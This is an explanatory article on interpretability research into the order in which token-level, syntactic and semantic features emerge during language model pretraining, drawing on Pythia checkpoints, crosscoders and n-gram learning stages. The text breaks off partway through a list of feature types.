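# The Order in Which Token, Syntactic and Semantic Features Emerge During Language Model Pretraining

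## Checkpoints, features and the three levels compared

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It starts pretraining, the long first stage of its development, with random weights, so its first predictions are random guesses. By the end it predicts text fluently and has internal representations of particular words, grammatical categories and meanings. Researchers can study the order in which these appear because some developers publish copies of a model saved during training. In a common account, models learn single words and short word sequences first, grammar next and abstract meaning last. Two other accounts conflict with that order, and all three are based on the same few models and a few measuring tools.

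### Prediction, loss and checkpoints

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, generally of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example "This is preposterous!", which a tokenizer might split into six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. During training, the correct answer is the next token in the text.

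The loss measures how far off the prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it is close to 0 when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Developers track the average over many tokens. A model with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss starts near 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000. Training then proceeds in repeated steps, each of which computes the loss on a batch of text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. According to Chang and Bergen, a step usually covers between 100,000 and 4 million tokens, and pretraining usually runs for 100,000 to 1 million steps.

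This procedure uses no labels for grammar or meaning. If a model learns to separate plural nouns from singular ones, it is presumably because doing so improves its predictions.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a known training step. Researchers can load it and run the model as if training had stopped there. By comparing checkpoints, they can assign a feature or ability an emergence time, which is the step at which it appears under a stated rule that varies between studies.

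### Features, and three tools for finding them

Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, which is the same in every sentence. The model's layers then transform that vector and mix in information from other tokens, which in the models discussed here are only the earlier ones. After a few layers, "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

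A feature is a direction in the space of a model's activations. A model has a feature for plural nouns if its activations reach far along one direction when the input contains a plural noun, and hardly at all otherwise. The individual numbers in an activation vector, often called neurons, seldom match anything a person can name. Models fit in more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* broke a layer of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), superposition works only if each feature is rarely active, because otherwise the overlapping directions interfere with one another.

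A sparse autoencoder relies on that rarity. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum stays close to the original vector while using few directions. Nobody chooses the features in advance. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which each feature is most active and writes a label for it, so a label such as "plural-noun detector" is an interpretation of those passages.

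Sparse autoencoders are hard to use for tracking features over time because an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint has its own dictionary, and nothing links entry 500 in that dictionary to entry 500 in the next. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a variant that researchers have since applied to this problem. A crosscoder takes the activations that several checkpoints produce for the same text and returns one shared list of active features. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the length of that vector, the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present there. When the norm is close to zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to reconstructing that checkpoint's activations, and researchers treat it as absent.

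Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once, with as many as 98,304 features. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time with a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which roughly 90 to 230 were active on an average token. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things and to be active on a lot of text, which makes them hard to interpret. This weakness matters for studying emergence because the features of interest are those present at one checkpoint and missing from another.

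To build a probe, a researcher starts with labels, such as the part of speech of every word in a set of sentences, and trains a small classifier to recover them from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds on words it has not seen, the activations carry the information. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in these models, stresses that the model may still not use that information. To show that it does, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by switching a feature off and checking whether the predictions change. Only 19 percent of the reviewed studies intervene in this way.

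Many papers also test behavior alone, using minimal pairs. Each pair consists of a correct sentence and an incorrect one that differ in one grammatical respect, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The standard English collection is BLiMP, which includes a pair contrasting "The octopi have" with "The octopi has".

### One sentence at three levels

Take the unfinished sentence "The teachers near the desk are".

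A **token feature** responds to one token or word piece, whatever its context. A feature for "desk" would be as active on the fifth word here as it is in "help desk" or "desk lamp".

A **syntactic feature** responds to a grammatical class or relation. A feature for plural subjects would respond equally to "teachers", "octopi" and "rules" when they are subjects. The model needs such a feature for the sentence because it has to choose the verb just after "desk", a singular noun. N-gram statistics, the frequencies of single tokens, adjacent pairs and longer runs, would mislead it there, since "desk is" is surely more common than "desk are". BLiMP includes similar cases, such as "The granddaughters of every customer", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject.

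A **semantic feature** responds to a meaning shared by different words or phrases. For example, a feature for people who teach would be active on "teachers", "tutor" and "professor". Bayazit and colleagues found a single feature in BLOOM, a multilingual model, that was active on the English "chief", the Spanish "jefe", the Portuguese "chefe" and a Hindi word with the same meaning.

Features often fit more than one of these levels. In Pythia, an English-language model, Bayazit and colleagues found a feature that is active on plural nouns for human beings, such as "people", "students" and "bloggers", and so combines a grammatical property with a semantic one. In a training run of 300 billion tokens, this feature hardly affects the model's choice of verb after 1 billion tokens but affects it strongly after 4 billion. That is very early if the feature is classified as semantic, but not unusual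 if it is classified as syntactic.

Another of their features is active on the singular noun "woman". It could be a token feature or a concept, and telling which would take further tests, such as checking whether "lady" or a translation also activates it. Their feature for "man" is easier to classify as a token feature, because it is also active on "manned aircraft", which contains the same letters but has a different meaning. Word-piece detectors can evidently have a grammatical function too, since one for words ending in "-ists" raises the probability of plural verbs. A similar detector for "-ans", as in "vans", might also do this, because many English words with that ending are plural nouns. Prepositions form a grammatical class, but the common ones are so few that a feature that detects them could be a memorized list.

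Researchers also differ on which features are syntactic and which are semantic. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) counts part of speech as syntactic. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which the separation of verbs from nouns is an example of semantic structure. Verb classes are just as hard to categorize. "Give" and "sell" take a recipient after "to", while "go" and "walk" take a destination, and this difference involves both sentence structure and the meanings of the verbs.

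Linguists call this area the syntax-semantics interface, and models handle it less well than plain grammar. In the BLiMP scores collected by Graichen and colleagues, median accuracy was above 85 percent for every kind of agreement and below 75 percent for several interface phenomena, including the patterns of nouns that verbs allow. If a study tests syntax with agreement and semantics with interface phenomena, syntax may come first in its results partly because agreement is easier.

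### The public checkpoint series

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can tell which features emerge first, and few developers publish many checkpoints. Most of the work relies on *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models built for this kind of research. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, the team trained every size on the same text in the same order. This makes the sizes easy to compare, but agreement between them could partly reflect the order of the data.

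Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: the random starting point, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Papers label checkpoints by step or by token count, usually rounding to 2 million tokens a step. Bayazit and colleagues' labels convert as follows.

| Label | Step | Exact number of tokens | Share of training |
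|---|---|---|---|
| 128M | 64 | 134 million | 0.045% |
| 1B | 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 4B | 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 286B | 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Much of the dispute is about the first one or two percent of training. Even Pythia's checkpoints are sparse there, with none saved between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. Ge and colleagues place the start of most features around step 1,000, so researchers can't use these checkpoints to determine the order of events within those gaps.

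OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers much longer training. With *OLMo* (2024), Groeneveld and colleagues released models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each with more than 500 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. Bayazit and colleagues follow the 1-billion-parameter model to 3 trillion tokens, ten times the length of a Pythia run. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are closer to current practice, but their checkpoints reveal less about the start of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses an early-training series for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to about 76 billion tokens. The first checkpoint after random initialization therefore comes at roughly 2 billion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the earliest checkpoint in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) comes at 4.2 billion tokens.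 By about that point, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already chooses the right verb in more than 90 percent of BLiMP's agreement pairs, up from near chance at 128 million tokens. If OLMo 3 learns at a similar pace, its public checkpoints begin after it has learned much of basic agreement.

*BLOOM* (2024) describes the BigScience collaboration's multilingual model of the same name. The model is useful for studying whether separate features for French and English merge into one. However, the BLOOM suite has few checkpoints, and Biderman and colleagues count only eight for the model with the fewest.

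The last series consists of copies of GPT-2, a design that OpenAI published in 2019. Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models trained five small versions (124 million parameters) and five medium ones (355 million) on a public collection of web pages. According to Stanford CRFM (2021), each run lasted 400,000 steps and produced 610 checkpoints. The five runs of each size repeat the same experiment with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting weights and the order of the data. Pythia's conversion from steps to tokens does not apply to these models.

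### The three positions

According to the staged view, a model first learns features for single tokens and short word sequences, then syntactic features, and finally abstract semantic features. According to the class-first view, a model learns how a whole class of words behaves before it learns what is specific to each word. Jian and Manning (2026) defend this view in *Humans and transformer LMs*, using the small GPT-2 runs. According to the simultaneous view, syntactic and semantic information appear together, early in training. Papadimitriou and Prince supply the main evidence for this view.

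The evidence for each position comes from a different part of the model, so the positions do not directly conflict. The crosscoder studies that support the staged view examine activations in a middle layer, Jian and Manning examine predictions, and Papadimitriou and Prince examine embeddings, before the model has added any context.

Researchers disagree on four questions. The first is how to decide whether a feature has emerged. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) built simulated learners that only memorize individual words, yet some of them appear to learn classes first by Jian and Manning's own criteria. The second is whether syntax arrives suddenly, with a visible drop in the loss, or builds up gradually. The third is whether the same order appears in larger models, with new random seeds and on different data. The fourth is what causes the order if it does recur.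 Possible causes are how often each pattern appears in the text, how complex it is, and the need for one feature to be in place before another can form.

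## The staged view: word frequencies and word pairs are learned first

The first step of the staged view has strong support. Early in pretraining, a model's predictions come to match how often each token occurs in the training text, and soon afterwards how often each token follows the one before it. Researchers have seen this in older recurrent networks and in transformers, the design behind current language models, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The implications for features are less clear, because an untrained network already has directions for individual tokens, and some of what a model learns about word frequencies is in its output weights, which a crosscoder trained on a middle layer's activations does not cover.

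### Two distributions and their entropies

A unigram distribution gives each token's probability regardless of context. A bigram distribution gives it in light of the token just before. Take a toy language with four tokens, whose only text repeats this line forever:

*the cat the dog the cat the bird*

Half of the tokens are "the", a quarter are "cat", an eighth are "dog", and an eighth are "bird". These proportions are the unigram distribution. The bigram distribution has a separate set of proportions for each preceding token. The token after "the" is "cat" half of the time, "dog" a quarter of the time, and "bird" a quarter of the time. The token after any of the animals is "the".

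The entropy of a distribution is the lowest average loss a model can reach using only that distribution. For a distribution Q it equals −Σ Q(x) log Q(x), in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The unigram entropy of the toy language is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. With the bigram distribution, the entropy of the next word is 1.5 bits after "the" and zero after an animal. Each case covers half of the text, so the average is 0.75 bits. A model that also uses earlier words can reach a lower loss.

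| What the model uses | Lowest possible loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all four tokens equally likely) | 2.00 |
| Token frequencies (unigram) | 1.75 |
| The previous token (bigram) | 0.75 |
| The previous two or three tokens | 0.25 |
| The previous four tokens | 0.00 |

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far a model's predictions are from such a distribution. If P is the model's distribution and Q the reference, the divergence is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. An untrained model that gives each token of the toy language a probability of one quarter has a divergence of 0.25 bits from the unigram distribution, and the divergence falls to zero as the model learns the frequencies.

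A fall to near zero shows that the model has learned the unigram distribution, but it may have learned more. A model that predicted the toy language perfectly would assign probability 1 to "the" at half of the positions, to "cat" at a quarter, and so on, so its average prediction over the text would match the unigram distribution exactly. Its individual predictions would each be far from that distribution, however, and its loss would be 0 bits, compared with 1.75 bits for a model that had learned only word frequencies.

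### The unigram and bigram stages

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two recurrent networks and two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT. They computed the divergence from each reference distribution for each prediction, then averaged the results. In all four models, the divergence from the unigram distribution fell at first and then rose. The divergence from the bigram distribution reached its lowest point later and then rose too. The rises show that the models had temporarily relied too much on these statistics.

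This stage makes predictions worse for rare words. Before training, a model gives "lollipop" the same probability as any other token. As Chang and Bergen's recurrent network learned word frequencies, its probability for "lollipop" fell below chance, even in sentences where "lollipop" was the right answer. The change still lowers the average loss because such sentences are rare.

Part of the early fall in bigram divergence comes from learning unigrams. In the toy language, the equal-odds model is on average 1.25 bits from the bigram distribution, while a model that has learned only unigram frequencies is 1 bit from it. Both figures put the reference distribution first in the formula, as Chang and Bergen do. Their models kept approaching the bigram distribution after they had begun to move away from the unigram one, and this is the evidence for a separate bigram stage.

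In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated artificial text from the unigram and bigram frequencies of Pythia's training data and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. Context doesn't help predict the next token in the unigram text, so a model that has learned only token frequencies does about as well as possible, and one whose predictions also depend on grammar does worse. On both kinds of text, the loss reached a low between steps 64 and 256, with the unigram low first, then rose until about step 1,000. The lows fall between 134 million and 537 million tokens, within the first 0.2 percent of training.

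After that the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text in the current input, rather than to a return to simple statistics. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss on bigram text was flat across each sequence at early checkpoints, but after step 8,000 it declined from the start of a sequence to the end. The later model seems to use the first tokens to identify what kind of text it has been given.

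The stages are also visible in what models write. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five small GPT-2 models and had them complete 100 passages at many checkpoints. At step 100, 99.8 percent of the output consisted of "the", commas and periods. At step 1,000, 86.5 percent of completions contained the phrase "of the first", and most of those repeated the phrase. By step 10,000 the models generally wrote coherent sentences. Each step covered about 33,000 tokens, far fewer than a Pythia step, so the step numbers are not directly comparable.

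### Longer sequences

In the same five runs, Chang and colleagues found that the models' predictions were most similar to those of a unigram model around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the same progression in two non-transformer architectures.

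*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what changes inside a model at these points. Their two-layer transformer came closest to bigram statistics around step 900, within 0.3 nats (about 0.4 bits) of the bigram entropy. Removing its information about token positions hurt its predictions only after that, and over the next few thousand steps it learned common sequences of three and four tokens. This makes sense because a model can predict from the current token alone without using token positions, but needs them to tell "dog bites" from "bites dog".

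Two other studies describe the same pattern. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made copies of a natural-language dataset that keep only the interactions among limited numbers of tokens. Their transformers stopped improving on the low-order interactions while still learning the higher-order ones. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses an artificial grammar whose rules expand a symbol into two or three others, and derives the entropy that corresponds to an initial stage of learning trigrams. The unit that models learn first may therefore depend on the data.

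None of this shows that models prefer short patterns because they are short. A five-token sequence can't be more common than the pairs inside it, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training dynamics, raises the possibility that the bias is actually towards frequent patterns.

### A statistical phase and a feature phase

Ge and colleagues connected these stages to features. They measured the unigram and bigram divergences of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B across training, using 10 million tokens of text. Both divergences fell rapidly to low values early in training in both models. Their unigram formula does not include context, so it apparently compares token frequencies with the model's average prediction. A fully trained model would also score near zero on such a measure, so the fall alone does not prove that the models were relying on frequencies.

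The missing evidence comes from the training loss, which approached the entropies of the unigram and bigram distributions as the divergences levelled off. Belrose and colleagues put these entropies at 2.89 and 2.04 bits per byte for Pythia's training data. Any falling loss curve passes through those values, so the argument depends on the loss approaching them at the same time as the divergences level off. If the timing matches, the model at that point has learned the frequencies of tokens and token pairs and little else that helps its predictions.

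Few new sparse features had formed by then, since most start to grow only around step 1,000. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. In the first, the loss drops quickly as the model fits coarse frequencies. In the second, further gains come from sparse features.

Ge and colleagues also measured how much the features overlap. Each feature scores 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and less as overlap grows. Two equally strong features pointing the same way score ½ each. The sum of the scores indicates how many dimensions the features effectively fill. This sum fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it ended at about 70 percent of the 768 available dimensions. They interpret this to mean that the model squeezes its oldest features together to make room for new ones.

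### Token features in an untrained network

Those oldest features, which Ge and colleagues call initialization features, are present at step 0, before training begins. They weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, then fade gradually. When the team trained a crosscoder on each of Pythia-160M's twelve layers, most of the features in layers 0 and 1 were initialization features. The team also inspected such features by hand in a GPT-2 run and found that they carried token-level information.

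An untrained network can separate tokens because each token starts with its own random embedding. In 768 dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine magnitude of about 0.04 (1/√768), so a token such as "desk" has a direction that is nearly its own. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the embedding remains part of the sum. A sparse dictionary can recover these directions easily because each is active on one token and inactive on almost everything else.

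In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. A language model could often explain the resulting features about as well as those from trained models, especially for the larger Pythia models. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the explanations then did little better than chance. Features in a random network are evidently interpretable because each token always enters with the same vector. These features also stayed simple in deeper layers, whereas deeper features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens.

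The dip near step 128 falls within the period when Belrose and colleagues found Pythia closest to unigram and bigram statistics. The dip could come from how the features are measured rather than from a brief loss of information about which token is which, although this is a guess. Ge and colleagues scale the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length, so if a large component appears in all the activations, the measured norms of the other features shrink. They use this effect to explain the weak initialization features at the start of the GPT-2 run, where large position vectors dominate the activations.

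The claim that token features emerge first is thus partly true before training begins. Dating each feature to the first checkpoint where it has a sizeable decoder norm will place these features at step 0, whatever happens in training. But in the random network, these features do not help predict the next token, and the direction for "desk" is no more related to the one for "desks" than to the one for "the".

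Training does not have to create these directions, which may be one reason models learn bigrams so early. Predicting from word frequencies requires no information about the input, and predicting from word pairs requires only the identity of the current token, which the random embeddings already supply.

### Where the statistics are in the model

Token frequencies, unlike token identities, are absent from an untrained model. A model makes a prediction by comparing its last activation vector with the rows of the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found one direction that the readout maps to roughly the unigram distribution of the training text. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, no such direction exists at step 0. Within a few hundred steps, the mismatch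 between the frequencies it encodes and the real ones falls about tenfold.

This complicates the claim that the first phase produces no features. A crosscoder on a middle layer does not cover the readout, and its training penalizes features that are active on most tokens, as a general tendency towards common words would be. Models also keep using the direction after the unigram stage. Liu and colleagues found that the predictions of trained Llama models depend on it heavily at the start of a passage and less as informative context builds up.

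Bigram learning also overlaps with the feature phase, because the model keeps improving its knowledge of word pairs while it learns other things. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights outside the embeddings and normalization layers are set to zero. In Pythia-1B, 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions. Most of them were in the parts of the layers that process each token separately, especially in the first layer. These subnetworks matched bigram statistics best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. By then, according to Ge and colleagues, sparse features had been forming for some 3,000 steps.

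The readout also affects when each stage appears to happen, because all measurements based on predictions pass through it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights instead of to activations, and found that Pythia's readout reorganizes most between about steps 512 and 1,600. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B prefers "is" over "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", as a model relying on the pair "cabinet is" would. When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same activation vector, the preference switched to "are". The activations therefore already contained information about the plural subject while the model's own output still favored the wrong verb.

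## The staged view: detectors for single tokens give way to detectors for grammar and concepts

Sparse dictionaries can show which features carry grammatical information, such as whether a subject is plural, and when each one appears during training. Four research teams have applied them to checkpoints, and all four report that features for particular tokens come early and features for wider groups of words come later. Their work provides much less evidence on whether syntax comes before semantics, because two of the teams sorted features into tokens and concepts, a third scored them by complexity, and the fourth studied only features that affect verb agreement.

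### A new autoencoder for each checkpoint

The simplest approach is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and compare the kinds of features they learn. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn* with llm-jp-3-1.8B, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English and Japanese. They trained the autoencoders on the output of layer 12, halfway through the model, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240, the final step. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and could use only 32 of them for any one token.

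For each feature, the team collected up to 50 texts that activated it most strongly. They then labelled the first 100 features at each checkpoint by hand. They called a feature token-level if it was active on a single token, such as "cat". They called it concept-level if it was active on expressions with the same meaning, such as "cat" and its Japanese equivalent, or with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". They marked the rest as uninterpretable.

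Over the six checkpoints, the share of token-level features rose before the share of concept-level features did, and uninterpretable features became steadily rarer. At step 100, one feature was active on "Earl" in a nobleman's title, on "pollution", and on a Japanese phrase meaning "Japan's". At step 10,000, one feature was active on "known" in phrases like "also known as", and another on the Japanese word for equipment. By the end of training, one feature was active on passages that define a term, in English or Japanese, and another on descriptions of a substance, such as "colorless liquid".

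This matches the staged view, but the samples are small and the checkpoints are far apart. One hundred features are 0.3 percent of each dictionary, and each checkpoint comes about ten times later than the one before. The training corpus has 1.7 trillion tokens, so a step covers roughly 2 million tokens if the model went through the corpus about once. The gap between steps 1,000 and 10,000 would then span about 2 billion to 20 billion tokens. Pythia-1B learns most of basic agreement by 4 billion tokens, which falls within that gap. The labels also have no category for grammar. A detector for plural nouns would have to count as a loose concept or as uninterpretable, so the results can't show where syntax belongs in the order.

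The version that appeared at a conference in November 2025, under a new title, no longer includes the hand-labelled analysis. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, instead covered every layer of five models, from 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and scored the features automatically. Their "monosemanticity" score compares two entropies. The first measures how varied a feature's activating tokens are. The second measures how varied they are after tokens with similar embeddings have been grouped together:

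monosemanticity = 1 − (entropy over groups) / (entropy over tokens)

In their example, 50 percent of a feature's activations are on "dog", 40 percent on "cat" and 10 percent on "hat". The token entropy is 0.41 with base-10 logarithms. Grouping "dog" and "cat" lowers the entropy to 0.14, so the score is about 0.66. If a feature is active on only one token, both entropies are zero, and the team sets the score to 1.

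Because of that rule, the score can't separate token features from concept features. A perfect detector for "known" and a perfect detector for animals would both score 1. In layer 14 of the largest model, the average score was low until about 400 million tokens, rose until about 4 billion, and then stayed high. Two of the features that Inaba and colleagues show from the 4-billion-token checkpoint score 1.00. One is active on "give", "gave" and "given", and the other on Japanese names of countries. The country feature would have counted as concept-level under the first version's definitions, since Germany and Japan are related in the same way as cats and dogs.

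The published paper therefore supports a different order, in which features specific to English or Japanese emerge before features that cover both languages. At the end of training, one feature was active on "ritual", on the word piece "ceremon" and on the Japanese word for ritual. To test whether such features help prediction, the team took the 3.7-billion-parameter model after about 40 billion tokens of training and added part of the finished model's activations to its own. Adding the part that came from bilingual features lowered its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 22.43 to 21.96, compared with 22.28 for English-only features and 22.17 for Japanese-only features.

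### A dictionary passed from one checkpoint to the next

Separately trained autoencoders show how the mix of features changes, but they can't track a particular feature. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, addressed this by starting each autoencoder from the weights of the previous checkpoint's autoencoder and training it briefly on the new checkpoint's activations. A feature usually keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next, so a researcher can see what activates feature 500, for example, at each checkpoint. In one series for Pythia-410M, they trained the first autoencoder on 300 million tokens and the later ones on 5 to 15 million each.

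Xu and colleagues also sorted features into token features and concept features. One token feature is active on "century", while a concept feature for user authentication is active on both "authentication" and the code "getRole()". In layer 4 of Pythia-410M, token features were present at step 0, as expected from the random embeddings. Concept features formed during training, and in the team's examples, words with related meanings started to group together between steps 5,000 and 11,000.

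Among 256 randomly chosen features, the team found three kinds of history. Some features kept the same token throughout. Others changed to a new token or widened into a concept. The rest began as noise and settled on either a token or a concept. A feature can also narrow from a token to one meaning of that token. At step 0, one feature was active on "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "oil firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its strongest examples still included "a firm mattress", but by the end they all referred to businesses, such as "prestigious law firm".

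To measure how gradual this process is, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens, each in its passage, that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and measured how similar the model's activations were for those same 25 tokens:

progress = (average similarity among the 25) − (average similarity among random tokens)

The value for concept features started low, rose smoothly and levelled off, while the value for token features was high from the start. Features for the forms of one word, such as "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing", fell between the two.

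The starting value for token features is high largely because all 25 examples of a token such as "century" start from the same random embedding. Word-form features also start higher for this reason, since many of their 25 examples repeat the same form. The rise for concept features is better evidence of learning, because a random network would not be expected to give "authentication" and "getRole()" similar activations. Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards, starting with an autoencoder for the final checkpoint and retraining it on earlier ones. The overall pattern was the same, so the direction of retraining is unlikely to explain it.

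### How a crosscoder follows a feature

A crosscoder removes the need to pass a dictionary along, because it trains on all the checkpoints together. Take the token "teachers" in some passage. Each checkpoint t reads the passage and produces its own activation vector aₜ for that token. The crosscoder multiplies each vector by a matrix Eₜ that belongs to that checkpoint, adds up the results and applies a function σ that sets weak values to zero:

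f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)

The result, f, is one list of feature activations for all the checkpoints. A second set of matrices then turns this list back into an estimate of each checkpoint's activations:

âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

Here b and cₜ are learned constants. Column i of Dₜ, written dᵢₜ, is the vector for feature i at checkpoint t, and its length is the decoder norm. A feature needs a separate vector for each checkpoint because its direction keeps rotating even after its meaning has settled.

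Training minimizes the sum of two costs:

loss = Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets how heavily. Bayazit and colleagues use an Ω that leaves its input unchanged, so the penalty grows in proportion to the activation times the decoder norm. Ge and colleagues use a function that levels off, so a strongly active feature is penalized little more than a moderately active one. The penalty has to include the decoder norm because training could otherwise reduce it to almost nothing by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector long.

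This penalty is also why the norm indicates whether a feature is present. Suppose the crosscoder has a plural-noun feature with an activation of 2 on "teachers", but an early checkpoint has no such direction. If the feature's vector for that checkpoint had length 1.5, it would add a vector of length 3 that isn't in the real activations. With an otherwise perfect reconstruction, this would raise the squared error by 9, and the penalty would increase the loss further. Shrinking the vector to zero removes both the error and the penalty. At a later checkpoint that has the direction, the same vector reduces the error by more than the penalty adds to the loss.

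Ge and colleagues tested this reasoning with probes. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe on the checkpoint's activations to predict whether the crosscoder's feature was active. If the decoder norm measures a feature's presence, the probe should make large errors where the norm is small. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. The norm therefore indicates well how easily a probe can read the feature, but the test does not show whether the model uses it.

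### When features emerge in Pythia

Ge and colleagues applied this method to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using all 20 Pythia checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Apart from those present at initialization, most features started to form around step 1,000 and reached their greatest strength at various points afterwards. Some appeared abruptly, and others grew over a long period.

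Most of these emergent features also lasted. In Pythia-160M, the majority had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 percent, come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first appears at step 1,000 can be missing from at most one of them and still pass 60 percent. Most emergent features were therefore probably in place by about step 2,000, and differences in when they start can't explain much of the order. Features differ more clearly in when they peak.

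To test whether complex features come later, the team drew 100 emergent features at random and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of each from 1 to 5, based on its ten strongest examples. A 1 meant a single word or token, a 2 meant synonyms or words of one class, and a 3 meant phrases, categories or sentence structures. A 4 meant high-level semantic structure, and a 5 meant varied contexts with a common theme. Features with higher ratings tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.309 and a p-value of 0.002.

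A correlation of that size would be unlikely if the two were unrelated, but complexity accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in peak times (r² = 0.095). Many simple features must peak late and many complex ones early. The scale also mixes grammar with meaning, since synonyms and word classes both rate a 2. A stronger correlation would have supported a progression from simple to complex, but it still would not have shown that syntax comes before semantics.

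The differences were clearer when Ge and colleagues picked out particular types of features with fixed rules. In Pythia-6.9B they looked for three types:

- **Previous-token features** depend on the token just before the current one. To qualify, a feature had to have the same preceding token in more than 80 percent of its strongest activations, while no single current token accounted for more than 30 percent.
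- **Induction features** respond to repetition. If a passage contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, such a feature is active on the second "Ada" and helps predict "Lovelace", but is not active on the first.
- **Context-sensitive features** are active on many tokens of a few specific kinds of text and inactive elsewhere.

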